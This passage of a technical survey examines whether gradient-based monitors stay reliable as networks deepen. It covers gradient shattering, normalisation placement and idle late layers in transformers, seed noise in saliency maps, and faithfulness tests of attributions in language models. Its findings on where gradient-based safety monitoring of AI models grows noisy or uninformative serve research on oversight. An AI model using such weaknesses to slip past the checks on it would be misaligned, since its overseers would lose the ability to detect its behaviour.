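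To put a number on this, the researchers collected the gradients with respect to the input into a matrix Δ, with one column per image, and computed its effective rank:

r(Δ) = tr(ΔᵀΔ) / ‖Δ‖²

The ratio r is the total squared size of the gradients divided by the part that lies along their single most common direction. It is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and rises as they become less related. The researchers divided r by its value for random noise of the same dimensions and averaged the result over 30 batches. This normalized value rose much faster with depth in the plain networks than in the residual ones, where a smaller β slowed the rise.

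A simple saliency map displays these same gradients, so this experiment is the paper's most relevant to monitoring. But it confirms only the ordering of the designs, not the predicted rates, because it measures effective rank instead of the correlation used in the theorems. Balduzzi and colleagues also don't mention training the networks before taking these measurements.

Sankararaman and colleagues measured how much the weight gradients of different batches conflicted in trained convolutional networks of 16 to 100 layers. Conflict still increased with depth when the networks had only skip connections or only batch normalisation, but it stayed relatively low even in very deep networks that had both. This is consistent with Theorem 3, which also requires both, though conflict between batches is only indirect evidence about shattering.

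### Starting as a linear network

Gradients can also be kept from shattering at the start without any skip connections. Balduzzi and colleagues' "looks linear" initialisation gives each layer two rectified copies of its input, φ(x) and φ(−x), and starts them with opposite weights, W and −W. The rectifiers then cancel out:

W · φ(x) − W · φ(−x) = W · x

The whole network starts out linear, so its gradient is the same at every input. As training changes the two sets of weights differently, the network becomes non-linear.

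Balduzzi and colleagues used this method to train plain networks of up to 198 layers that matched residual ones. Networks with the same doubled rectifiers but ordinary starting weights got steadily worse with depth, so the doubling alone does not explain the result. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shattering, because the "looks linear" networks also started with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of a signal, while the others used He initialisation. This difference could matter a great deal. Sankararaman and colleagues studied purely linear networks, where shattering is impossible, and their guarantee against conflicting weight gradients still weakens with depth for ordinary random weights but not for orthogonal ones.

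*Dynamical Isometry for Residual Networks* (2022) later combined the "looks linear" structure with skip connections, as Balduzzi and colleagues had suggested. *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2022) adjusted the activation function instead, and its 50-layer network without skip connections nearly matched the residual version on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Transformers are harder to train without skip connections, and *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) describes training very deep ones this way as still a challenge.

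All these designs were meant to make deep networks train, and none of the experiments tested a monitor. Training benefits when gradients at different inputs agree, because each update then helps with many examples. A monitor also needs some agreement, but it has to distinguish between inputs too. In a network that is still exactly linear, the correlation between gradients is 1, and a saliency map made from the gradient would be identical for every image.

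## What happens to gradients in very deep transformers?

Transformers are residual networks, so their gradients also reach the early layers mainly through skip connections. Theory predicts that in the usual design, gradients grow only slowly as they pass back through an untrained network. In trained language models, many late layers barely change the signal passing through them, so they barely change the gradient either.

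A transformer layer has two modules, each with its own skip connection. Attention moves information between word positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The layer also contains normalisation steps, usually LayerNorm or a close variant, which rescale the vector at each position to a standard size. How depth affects gradients depends largely on where the designer puts these steps.

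### Three places to normalise

In this table, F is a module, J_F is its Jacobian and J_N is the Jacobian of a normalisation step. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a gradient unchanged.

| Placement | Output | Jacobian | Size of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | Norm(x + F(x)) | J_N · (I + J_F) | Constant |
| Pre-LN | x + F(Norm(x)) | I + J_F · J_N | Grows with depth |
| Peri-LN | x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | I + J_N · J_F · J_N | Grows with depth, but more evenly |

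The original transformer used post-LN, and pre-LN has since become the standard. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the third placement its name after noticing that the open models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 had adopted it with little explanation. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists Gemma 3 as another model that uses it.

For RMSNorm, a common variant of LayerNorm, the Jacobian is

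J_N = (√d / ‖x‖) · (I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

where d is the number of components in x, ‖x‖ is its length and x̂ is the unit vector in its direction. The bracket removes a single direction from the gradient, which matters little when d is in the thousands. The fraction divides the gradient by the typical size of a component of x.

In a pre-LN transformer, this division affects only the branch. As in residual networks with batch normalisation, the stream of an untrained model grows as √ℓ over ℓ modules, so the gradient through the branch shrinks as 1/√ℓ relative to the gradient through the skip connection. Post-LN instead resets the stream to its standard size after every addition, so the branches have the same relative weight at every depth. A post-LN transformer resembles a residual network that divides each layer's output by √2, where gradients keep their size but their correlation falls exponentially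 with depth.

Everett measured a related loss, that of the Jacobian's effective rank, in untrained networks of feed-forward modules. The effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the Jacobian transmits changes. With pre-LN, it levelled off as the network got deeper, but with post-LN it collapsed as fast as in a network without normalisation. The direction that J_N removes accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank, so the collapse came from the constant weight of the branches.

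Rank collapse would harm a monitor differently from shattering. The gradients of all possible outputs would point in nearly the same few directions, so a saliency map would look much the same whichever answer it was meant to explain. But post-LN networks whose rank had collapsed to 1–2% of its maximum also did little better than chance on CIFAR-10, so they are unlikely to be deployed.

### How fast gradients grow in untrained transformers

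Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated how the size of the gradient changes with depth. The quantity he used is the averaged partial Jacobian norm (APJN). For a transformer with B layers, the APJN from layer b to the last layer is

APJN = (1 / nd) · E[ ‖∂h_B / ∂h_b‖² ]

h_b is the residual stream after layer b, with d components at each of n positions. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and E is an average over random starting weights. If the layers between b and the output did nothing, the APJN would be 1. An APJN of 4 means that gradients are typically twice as large at layer b as at the output.

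In the simplified version of the calculation, attention leaves the APJN unchanged, because each position at first attends equally to all the others and this dilutes the derivatives. A feed-forward module in a pre-LN transformer multiplies the APJN by 1 + s/q, where q is the variance of the stream and s depends on the starting weights. Each layer adds s to the variance through its feed-forward module and a further amount a through attention, so q is about (s + a) · b after b layers. The factor for layer b is therefore

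1 + ζ/b, with ζ = s / (s + a)

Multiplying these factors from layer b to layer B gives approximately (B/b)^ζ. This is a power law, and its exponent ζ cannot exceed 1.

In Alekseev's experiments, the vision transformer's standard initial weights give ζ = 2/3. With this value, the APJN grows to about 6.3 between layer 128 and layer 8, so the gradient is about 2.5 times larger at layer 8 than at layer 128. In plain networks with badly chosen weights, the gradient can change by a factor of thousands over far fewer layers.

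The formula depends on b and B only through their ratio. For a monitor two-thirds of the way up, the APJN is about 1.3 in both a 40-layer and a 400-layer model. So relative position matters more than the number of layers above the monitor, at least for the size of gradients in untrained pre-LN transformers.

Some newer transformers replace LayerNorm with a function like tanh(αx), which squashes each component separately. Large inputs land on the flat part of the curve, but the average squared slope falls only as 1/√q, compared with 1/q for LayerNorm's corresponding factor. The factor for each layer becomes roughly 1 + c/√b, and the product grows as e^√(B/λ), where c and λ are constants that depend on the weights and on α. This stretched exponential grows faster than any power law but more slowly than an ordinary exponential. Doubling the depth of a pre-LN transformer at most doubles its APJN,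 but with tanh-like functions, each successive doubling multiplies the APJN by a larger factor.

Alekseev checked these predictions on untrained 128-layer vision transformers shown real images. In the middle and late layers, the predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values. He also trained shallower and deeper versions for up to 20 passes through CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The pre-LN models learned at about the same rate at every depth he tried, while those with an erf function, which is similar to tanh, stopped learning beyond a certain depth. A smaller α increased that depth.

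The APJN measures only the size of gradients, so it cannot show whether they shatter. If each feed-forward branch also halves the covariance between gradients at two inputs, as in Theorem 1 of Balduzzi and colleagues, their correlation falls roughly as B^(−ζ/2), which is about 0.2 for 128 layers. This estimate is probably pessimistic, because Theorem 1 requires the activations of different inputs to stay apart, and LayerNorm does not ensure this. In Alekseev's equations, even the activations at different positions within one input converge on the same direction.

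### The curse of depth

Training changes how the variance of the residual stream grows with depth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth for untrained pre-LN models and notes that modules near the output therefore have less influence on it. Kim and colleagues found the same linear growth at the start of training in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but by 6.3 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), the growth was exponential.

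Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this growth makes many late layers ineffective. The Jacobian of a pre-LN module is I plus a branch term, and the branch term is divided by the size of the stream. As the stream grows, the Jacobian approaches the identity. They bound the size of the whole network's Jacobian by a product with one factor per layer,

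1 + A/σ + B/σ²

where σ² is the variance of the stream at that layer, and A and B here are constants. If the variance grows exponentially, the later factors are so close to 1 that the product stays below a fixed limit however many layers there are. The derivation assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, which is not true after training, so the measurements matter more than the theorem.

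Sun and colleagues averaged each layer's Jacobian over many tokens in LLaMA2-7B and found that the late layers' Jacobians were close to the identity. They also deleted one layer at a time from several language models without retraining. In the pre-LN models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek, removing a late layer hardly changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In BERT-Large, an older post-LN model, removing an early layer had little effect, but removing a late one hurt performance. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two small models that differed only in the placement of normalisation, and found the same contrast.

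In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained pre-LN language models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers. They kept the width and other settings fixed and tuned the learning rate separately for each depth, so the comparison can isolate the effect of depth. They measured a layer's distance from the identity as ‖J − I‖, where J is the layer's Jacobian. This distance fell with depth, and the Jacobian of layer 30 in the 32-layer model was closer to diagonal than that of layer 10 in the 12-layer model.

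They also replaced each layer with the linear function that best fitted its inputs and outputs. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by more than 10%.

| Layers | Effective layers | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 13.47 |

Adding 20 layers produced only six more effective ones, though the model kept improving. The paper's reported share of effective layers fell from 0.75 to 0.53, but its layer counts give 1.00 and 0.56. Both sets of figures show a clear decline, but its size is uncertain.

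### Why clean gradients may come from idle layers

A near-identity layer barely changes the signal, so a gradient passes through it almost unchanged. Everett similarly argues that pre-LN preserves the rank of the Jacobian for the same reason that its deep layers become ineffective. Steady gradients in a deep transformer are therefore weak evidence that monitoring works at great depth, since they may only show that the network is effectively shallower than its layer count suggests.

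The test with linear replacements is especially relevant to attribution patching because a gradient predicts finite changes through a linear layer exactly. A layer that a linear function can replace should therefore add little linearisation error. If so, the error in Muhtar and colleagues' models should depend more on the number of effective layers, which rose from 12 to 18, than on the total, which rose from 12 to 32. However, they did not compare gradient estimates with real interventions, and a linear replacement that works on ordinary text might fail on the unusual prompts that a safety monitor has to catch.

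Small contributions can also add up. In an untrained pre-LN network with 100 modules, the last branch contributes about a tenth as much to the gradient as its skip connection, ignoring a constant that depends on the activation function. The contributions of different branches point in unrelated directions, so they combine like the steps of a random walk. For the last 50 modules together, the total is

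√(1/51 + 1/52 + … + 1/100) ≈ 0.83

of the skip connection's contribution. The last 500 modules of a 1,000-module network give the same figure. So each late layer gets closer to the identity as the network deepens, but the upper half as a whole does not. Everett measured a total of 2.4 for all the branches in a 384-layer pre-LN network, close to the 2.6 that this calculation gives, and 14 with post-LN.

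If training makes the variance grow exponentially, the upper half's total should be smaller than in this calculation. Gradients from its layers would then be even cleaner, but the layers would be less worth monitoring. A monitor placed there might be accurate mainly because the important computation had already happened in earlier layers.

Results for untrained networks may not carry over to trained ones in other ways too. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 156 untrained transformers with eight trained models of 28 to 48 layers. It measured how easily a document's activations could be told apart from those of other documents, and how many directions the activations within a document spanned. In most untrained networks, both quantities kept drifting with depth, towards either collapse or noise, but in all eight trained models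 they entered the same narrow range after about a tenth of the layers and stayed there. The study didn't measure gradients, but gradients depend on activations, so an exponent derived for random weights is at best a rough guide to a deployed model.

### Do gradients decay exponentially instead?

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, a preprint from January 2026, claim that gradients in pre-LN transformers shrink exponentially on the way back to the early layers. They call this gradient starvation and conclude that language models should be wider and shallower. Their formula for the gradient at layer ℓ of a model with D layers and width W is

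‖∇_ℓ‖ ≈ ‖∇_D‖ · e^(−(D−ℓ)/τ), with τ ≈ 2.06 · W^0.44

In Alekseev's power law, by contrast, gradients get slightly larger towards the early layers.

The theoretical argument for the decay is weak. Fahim and Karim state that each layer's Jacobian has a size of at most 1 + σ/√W, where σ is a constant, and multiply these limits together. The product is an upper limit that grows with the number of layers, so it restricts how much the gradient can grow but cannot show that the gradient shrinks. Elsewhere they sketch a different argument, in which τ is proportional to W, and then adopt the exponent 0.44 because it fits their data.

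The decay rate therefore rests on measurements. Fahim and Karim measured gradient sizes after 1,000 training steps, while the learning rate was still rising towards its peak, and used one random seed. Alekseev averaged over several sets of random weights and derived his exponent before measuring anything, but his networks were untrained and processed images. Both results could accurately describe what each paper measured. But Fahim and Karim's explanation relies on random weights, and for untrained pre-LN networks the power law has much better support.

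Even if the formula is right, the decay is mild. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Extrapolating the formula to that width gives a τ of about 130, so the gradient at the first layer would be 48% of the gradient at the last. That would not change the ranking in a saliency map, and a monitor that compared components in the first and last layers could correct for this roughly twofold difference.

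Fahim and Karim describe GPT-3's depth as more than four times its critical depth of 23 layers. They define critical depth as the depth at which the first layer's gradient falls to 1/e, or 37%, of the last layer's, but they estimate it from the loss. At width 512, the loss-based estimate is 15 layers, while the gradient formula gives 33. The measured gradient decay seems too small to explain why their deeper models did worse.

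The evidence that depth hurts is also mixed. At width 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32, each from a single run. In the largest comparison, a 64-layer model had a higher loss than a 32-layer one (2.417 against 2.298), but it was also much narrower and had 7% fewer parameters. All the models used the same peak learning rate, which may have suited some depths better than others. Muhtar and colleagues, who tuned the learning rate at each depth, found steady improvement from 12 to 32 layers.

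### Remedies for ineffective layers

Researchers have proposed several ways to make late layers more useful. Their experiments mostly measure loss, accuracy or how much each layer contributes, and none tests whether gradients correctly predict the effects of interventions.

Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the output of each normalisation step by √ℓ, where ℓ is the layer number. In a small model, it cut the variance of the last layer from about 175 to 25, and deleting a late layer then did more damage. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the training loss from 2.69 to 2.50. Sun and colleagues derived limits on gradient size, but their experiments measured loss, variance and the contribution of each layer.

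It is not obvious why LayerNorm Scaling should help. In an untrained network, dividing by √ℓ shrinks the branches while the stream still grows slowly, so late layers start out even closer to the identity. Any benefit must come from restraining variance growth during training. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, found no such benefit in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. With LayerNorm Scaling, the models' predictions reached their final form at an earlier layer than in ordinary models, which suggests that the scaled models used their late layers less.

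Kapl and colleagues had more success with growing a model during training. The method, MIDAS, starts with a few layers and repeatedly copies a block of four from the middle of the network. Their variant, LIDAS, differs slightly in which layers it copies. On one reasoning task, an ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Accuracy on mathematical word problems rose from 13.8% to 16.1% with MIDAS and 18.6% with LIDAS, although the loss was almost the same. These results concern accuracy and use of depth, not gradients.

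Muhtar and colleagues tested the effects of sparsity, which they define as anything that reduces how many parts of the network interact. Examples are weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, and mixture-of-experts designs, which run only some of the feed-forward networks for each token. Greater sparsity was associated with lower variance and more effective layers, and a combination of methods raised the average accuracy of a 32-layer model by 4.6 points. Their theory assumes that the inactive parts are chosen independently of the weights, and they acknowledge that this assumption fails when training produces the sparsity.

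Among these remedies, only Peri-LN's experiments tracked gradient size as well as loss. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and found steadier gradients and lower loss than with pre-LN. They also showed that weight gradients can become unstable in pre-LN models because the gradient of a feed-forward module's last weight matrix is proportional to the activations entering it, which are sometimes enormous. Peri-LN divides this gradient by the size of the module's output. This could matter for detectors that compare weight gradients across prompts, since a few huge activations might otherwise dominate the comparison.

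*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports tests on the deepest networks. Normalisation steps usually multiply each component by a learned number called a gain, with a separate set of gains for each layer. LayerRoPE shares one set across all layers, then rotates it and scales it by a learned power of the layer number. It does this at both the input and the output of each module. LayerNorm Scaling also scales by a power of the layer number, but fixes the power at −½ and applies it only to inputs.

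Srivastava and Kanan compared transformer designs by training narrow language models with 48, 96, 192, 256, 384 and 512 layers, changing only the depth within each design. One of the designs is DeepNet, which uses post-LN and strengthens the skip connections.

| Design | Validation loss as layers increase |
|---|---|
| Post-LN | Training fails from 192 layers |
| Peri-LN | Gets worse beyond 96 layers |
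| LayerNorm Scaling | Gets worse beyond 96 layers |
| Pre-LN | Stops improving after 256 layers and gets worse at 512 |
| DeepNet | Improves at every depth, but stays well above LayerRoPE |
| LayerRoPE | Improves almost steadily up to 512 layers |

Tuning the learning rate separately for each design and depth did not change the ranking. However, the models had only 18 to 111 million parameters, and the main comparison used a single run per design at 512 layers. Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling did worse here than pre-LN, even though both restrain the variance that supposedly causes the curse of depth. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, LayerRoPE ended up with about four times the variance of pre-LN because it learned to scale down each module's input from the residual stream and scale up its output. Large variance may therefore matter less than whether each module can adjust to it.

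These depth tests measured only loss, so they do not show which design would be easiest to monitor. Pre-LN models that gain nothing from their last few hundred layers may still pass clean gradients through those layers. A model that uses all 512 layers would probably predict text better, but its gradients would pass through more non-linear computation, which could make attribution patching less accurate.

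## Do saliency maps of trained networks get noisier with depth?

In image classifiers, the simplest saliency maps get noisier with depth, meaning they depend more on the random choices made during training. Some other kinds of map depend on them less as depth increases, and maps from deeper networks locate the object in a picture about as well as maps from shallower ones. Recent tests on language models vary depth together with size, so they don't show whether depth itself makes maps noisier in those models.

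### Measuring seed noise

The most direct measurement is by Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023). They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images, and all reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy. For each test image, the researchers computed the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels in every copy. They then took the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each pixel's gradient across the copies, and compared their sizes:

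SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 1 when the part of the map that the copies share is as large as a typical copy's deviation from it. ResNet18 averaged 0.589, so the seed noise was about 70% larger than the signal. For a picture of a golf ball, a single network could highlight an area that barely overlapped the area highlighted in the mean map.

If the copies deviate from the mean independently, the ratio also gives the approximate cosine similarity between two of their maps, SNR² / (1 + SNR²), which is 0.26 for ResNet18. Even 30 unrelated maps would give a ratio of about 1/√30, or 0.18, because they don't cancel out completely.

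In a further experiment, giving every copy the same starting weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83, so both the starting weights and the random choices during training must contribute to this noise.

### Depth, width and non-linearity

To isolate the effect of depth, Woerl and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple clothing pictures. They varied the depth from one to four convolutional layers and the width from 4 to 128 filters. They also switched two non-linear steps on and off: rectifiers and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood). They trained 20 networks for every combination.

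Each added layer lowered the ratio. Extra width raised it roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of filters. The proposed explanation is that wider networks average over more paths. Non-linearity had the largest effect, with rectifiers and max-pooling each lowering the ratio sharply.

Shattering cannot explain all of the noise. A network with neither rectifiers nor max-pooling is linear, so its gradients cannot shatter, yet linear networks with several layers produced noisier saliency maps than the simplest networks did. Woerl and colleagues suggest that training may reach different solutions from different starting points, or may amplify small numerical differences.

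Four layers is very shallow by current standards. The evidence for deeper networks is a comparison of ResNet18 and ResNet101, which have 18 and 101 layers. The table gives the ratio for several kinds of saliency map. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients combine gradients from several inputs, and DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input. SHAP and LIME vary which parts of the image are present to estimate how much each part contributes. GradCAM weights the feature maps of one convolutional layer by their average gradients.

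| Method | Imagenette, ResNet18 | Imagenette, ResNet101 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.555 | 0.435 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.742 | 0.744 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.789 | 0.878 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.628 | 0.554 |
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.365 | 0.308 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.772 | 0.826 |
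| GradCAM, middle layer | 1.171 | 1.253 | 1.112 | 0.680 |
| GradCAM, last layer | 2.363 | 3.171 | 1.593 | 1.373 |

Only input gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP got noisier with depth on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. For input gradients on Imagenette, the change implies that the similarity between two networks' maps drops from about 0.26 to 0.16. SmoothGrad got less noisy on CIFAR-10 but much noisier on Imagenette, though its figures come from only 50 images per dataset.

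Last-layer GradCAM has an advantage in deep networks because its gradient passes back through only a linear layer and an averaging step, however deep the ResNet is. The number of layers the gradient passes through doesn't fully explain the results, though. The middle-layer ratio rose slightly on Imagenette, even though 8 convolutional layers follow the middle layer in ResNet18 and 78 follow it in ResNet101. GradCAM also averages each gradient over the whole image before using it, which probably removes some of the noise.

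GradCAM's high ratios also don't prove it is better than the other methods, because its maps usually contain only positive values, which don't cancel when averaged. Even random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.73.

The size of the depth effect is uncertain. When Woerl and colleagues retrained ResNet18 on Imagenette with a slower, more conventional method, the input-gradient ratio was 0.79 instead of 0.59. That difference is larger than the one between ResNet18 and ResNet101. ResNet101 also has wider layers and a different block design, and the extra width may hide part of the effect of depth. On CIFAR-10, the input gradients of VGG19, a plain network with only 19 layers, were as noisy as those of ResNet101, with a ratio of 0.436.

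### What seed noise means for a monitor

Woerl and colleagues treated seed noise as error because they wanted to use saliency maps to learn about data, such as which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will grow. For an operator monitoring one deployed model, the same noise may reflect what that network relies on.

Results from methods that need no gradients suggest that some of the variation is real. LIME treats the network as a black box, and its ratio was still below 1 in both ResNets, although its random sampling adds some noise. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) compared attention weights, which come straight from the forward pass, and found that 40–60% of the most important units differed between seeds. In *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), three vision transformers trained on the same data with different seeds each fell into a different class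 of explanation: aligned, inverted or unexplainable.

The signal-to-noise ratio only compares maps with one another, so it doesn't show how much of the seed noise in gradients reflects real differences between the networks. To find out, researchers would have to change the pixels that each map highlights and check whether that network's output responds.

Seed noise does matter to an operator who retrains a model and wants to keep the old monitor. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced an explanation. They defined consistency as

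C = 1 − 2 · |accuracy − 0.5|

which is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. Neural networks averaged about 33%, while support vector machines, an older type of model whose training has a single best solution, scored 94%. For small networks that read handwritten digits and differed only in their seed, the classifier was right about 97% of the time.

This measure can exaggerate how much explanations differ, since one small but constant difference is enough to identify a network. But such a difference could also cause errors when a detector trained on one network's maps is applied to its successor. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the same instability also affects anything people do based on an attribution, such as steering or editing a model.

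Coarse conclusions seem to change less than fine ones when a network is retrained. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) computed gradient attributions for neural networks that plan delivery routes, using four seeds for each design. The most important stop on the route matched in only about half of the comparisons between seeds. The most important family of features matched in 95–99% of comparisons for one design, but in only about 63% for some others. Similarly, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found stable results across seeds after combining the maps of a whole dataset, even though individual maps can vary.

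Seed noise in explanations depends on the task as well as the architecture. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model for each dataset and compared the explanations of equally accurate copies. They computed the explanations with layer-wise relevance propagation, a modified backward pass, and correlated each copy's explanation with the average of the others. The correlation was almost perfect when the presence of the name "John" or "James" decided the answer, but fell to about 0.7 when the only clue to a class was the absence of "John". Depth was the same in both cases, so a difference in seed noise between two studies may have little to do with the depth of their networks.

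### Steady maps can still be uninformative

A map with low seed noise can still be a bad map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, working down from the output layer. In another, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised them. A map that reflects what the network learned should change in both tests.

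Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided Backprop, which sets negative gradients to zero at each rectifier during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Such a method would score very well on seed noise because its maps depend little on the network. Integrated Gradients maps also still showed the object's outline after randomization, although the signs of their scores changed almost immediately.

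These checks cannot rule out shattering either. They test whether a map changes when the weights change, and a map of pure noise would pass if the noise depended on the weights.

Smoothing raises a similar problem. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compared networks whose training sets differed in a single example. More smoothing made the networks' maps more similar to each other, but also less similar to their unsmoothed versions. An operator who smooths a map until it is stable may therefore lose some information specific to the deployed model.

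### Do maps from deeper networks miss the object?

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compares saliency maps with outlines people drew around the relevant part of each image. If an outline contains K pixels, the score is the share of the map's K highest-ranked pixels that fall inside it. A random map scores, on average, the fraction of the image that the outline covers.

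The table shows scores for plain input gradients in residual networks trained from scratch, averaged over three seeds. One set of chest X-rays shows COVID-19 infections, and the other shows pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

| Map | COVID-19 X-rays | Pets | Pneumothorax X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.283 | 0.337 | 0.024 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.290 | 0.341 | 0.022 |
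| ResNet-50 | 0.288 | 0.331 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.020 |

The scores barely change with depth. Three DenseNets, which connect each layer to many earlier ones, show no consistent trend between 121 and 201 layers either. These findings are compatible with the results of Woerl and colleagues, because maps from two seeds can differ at individual pixels and still be equally good on average.

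However, the test could easily miss a real decline. The shallowest network's maps are only slightly better than random on two of the three datasets, so there is little room for deeper networks to do worse. The outlines also show where the disease or animal is, which may not be the part of the image the network used. If a network recognises a disease from a mark left by a particular hospital's scanner, an accurate map should highlight that mark and score badly.

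Some visible noise in saliency maps comes from how a network shrinks the image, not from its number of layers. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) traced a checkerboard pattern to convolutions that shrink the image by moving two pixels at a time. Neighbouring pixels are then multiplied by different weights, so they receive different gradients. Replacing these convolutions with smoother trained substitutes reduced the average difference between neighbouring pixels in gradient maps by 31.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most 0.17 percentage points. ResNet18 and ResNet101 shrink the image the same number of times, so extra depth does not add more of these steps.

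### How researchers test input attributions in language models

Nobody can mark which words a language model used, so researchers instead test faithfulness, which is whether an attribution matches the model's behaviour. They remove words according to their attribution scores and measure how the output changes. A fair test also needs a comparison with removing random words, because removing almost anything from a text affects the output.

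*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested two attribution methods, gradients and attention weights, on four tasks in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, it kept the 20% of tokens that the method scored highest, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. It repeated this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method's tokens beat, so 50% is chance.

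Gradient scores did worse than chance in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and task, compared with four for attention. Results varied widely:

| Task | Gradient win rates | Models below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 40.5% to 56.0% | 5 of 7 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews | 42.6% to 91.4% | 2 of 7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29.5% to 97.2% | 2 of 7 |
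| Topic of a news item | 39.1% to 60.7% | 5 of 7 |

In the failures, gradients often ranked words such as "a" at the start of a sentence highest and missed words such as "gorgeous". But Madsen and colleagues point out that removing a word is a large change, so poor scores may reflect linearisation error rather than noise.

The result also depends on how the researcher removes the words. Deletion leaves unnatural text, so Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing the unwanted tokens with ones from other examples. Replacement lowered the win rate for attention in Llama 3.2 on the sentence-pair task from 86.4% to 42.6%. On the same task, GPT-2's gradient win rate ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% depending on the wording of the prompt.

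*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that another common test is biased toward methods that give high scores. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so these methods keep more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and saliency scores kept 21, so the random scores did better (0.132 against 0.087). Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words.

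The corrected test covered three models and five datasets. Saliency beat random scores in 14 of 15 cases when the test kept the important words, but in only 8 of 15 when it removed them. One possible reason is that gradients find some of the words that support an answer but miss others from which the model can still recover it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports a related weakness in Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient methods, like the other methods the paper compares, did much worse on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

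### Depth and size in the language-model tests

These experiments don't isolate the effect of depth. The largest model in Huang and Chan's study, Llama-3.1-70B, has 80 layers, compared with 32 in the 8-billion-parameter version, but it is also twice as wide, and the researchers compressed its weights to four bits each. When they removed important words, saliency beat random scores on two of five datasets for this model and on three of five for each smaller model. That difference is too small to show a trend.

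A larger model can even have fewer layers than a smaller one. *ReAGent* (2024) used three GPT and three OPT models to study how size affects faithfulness. The GPT model with 6 billion parameters has 28 layers, while the one with 1.5 billion has 48, so ranking these models by size doesn't rank them by depth.

GPT-2, the 48-layer model, is both the smallest and the deepest in Basu and Chakraborty's study. Its average gradient win rate, 44%, was the lowest of the seven models. Depth may not be the reason, because GPT-2 is also the oldest of the models and got only 31–34% of the sentence pairs right when there were three possible answers, about what guessing would achieve. If a model is guessing, there may be little evidence in the text for an attribution to identify.

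Comparing faithfulness scores between models is risky. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that models react differently to masked text, so one model can score higher for reasons unrelated to its attributions. A better test would use models that differ only in depth, such as the 12- to 32-layer models Muhtar and colleagues trained. It would compare gradient scores with random scores within each model.

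## Do gradients inside language models still predict what an intervention would do?

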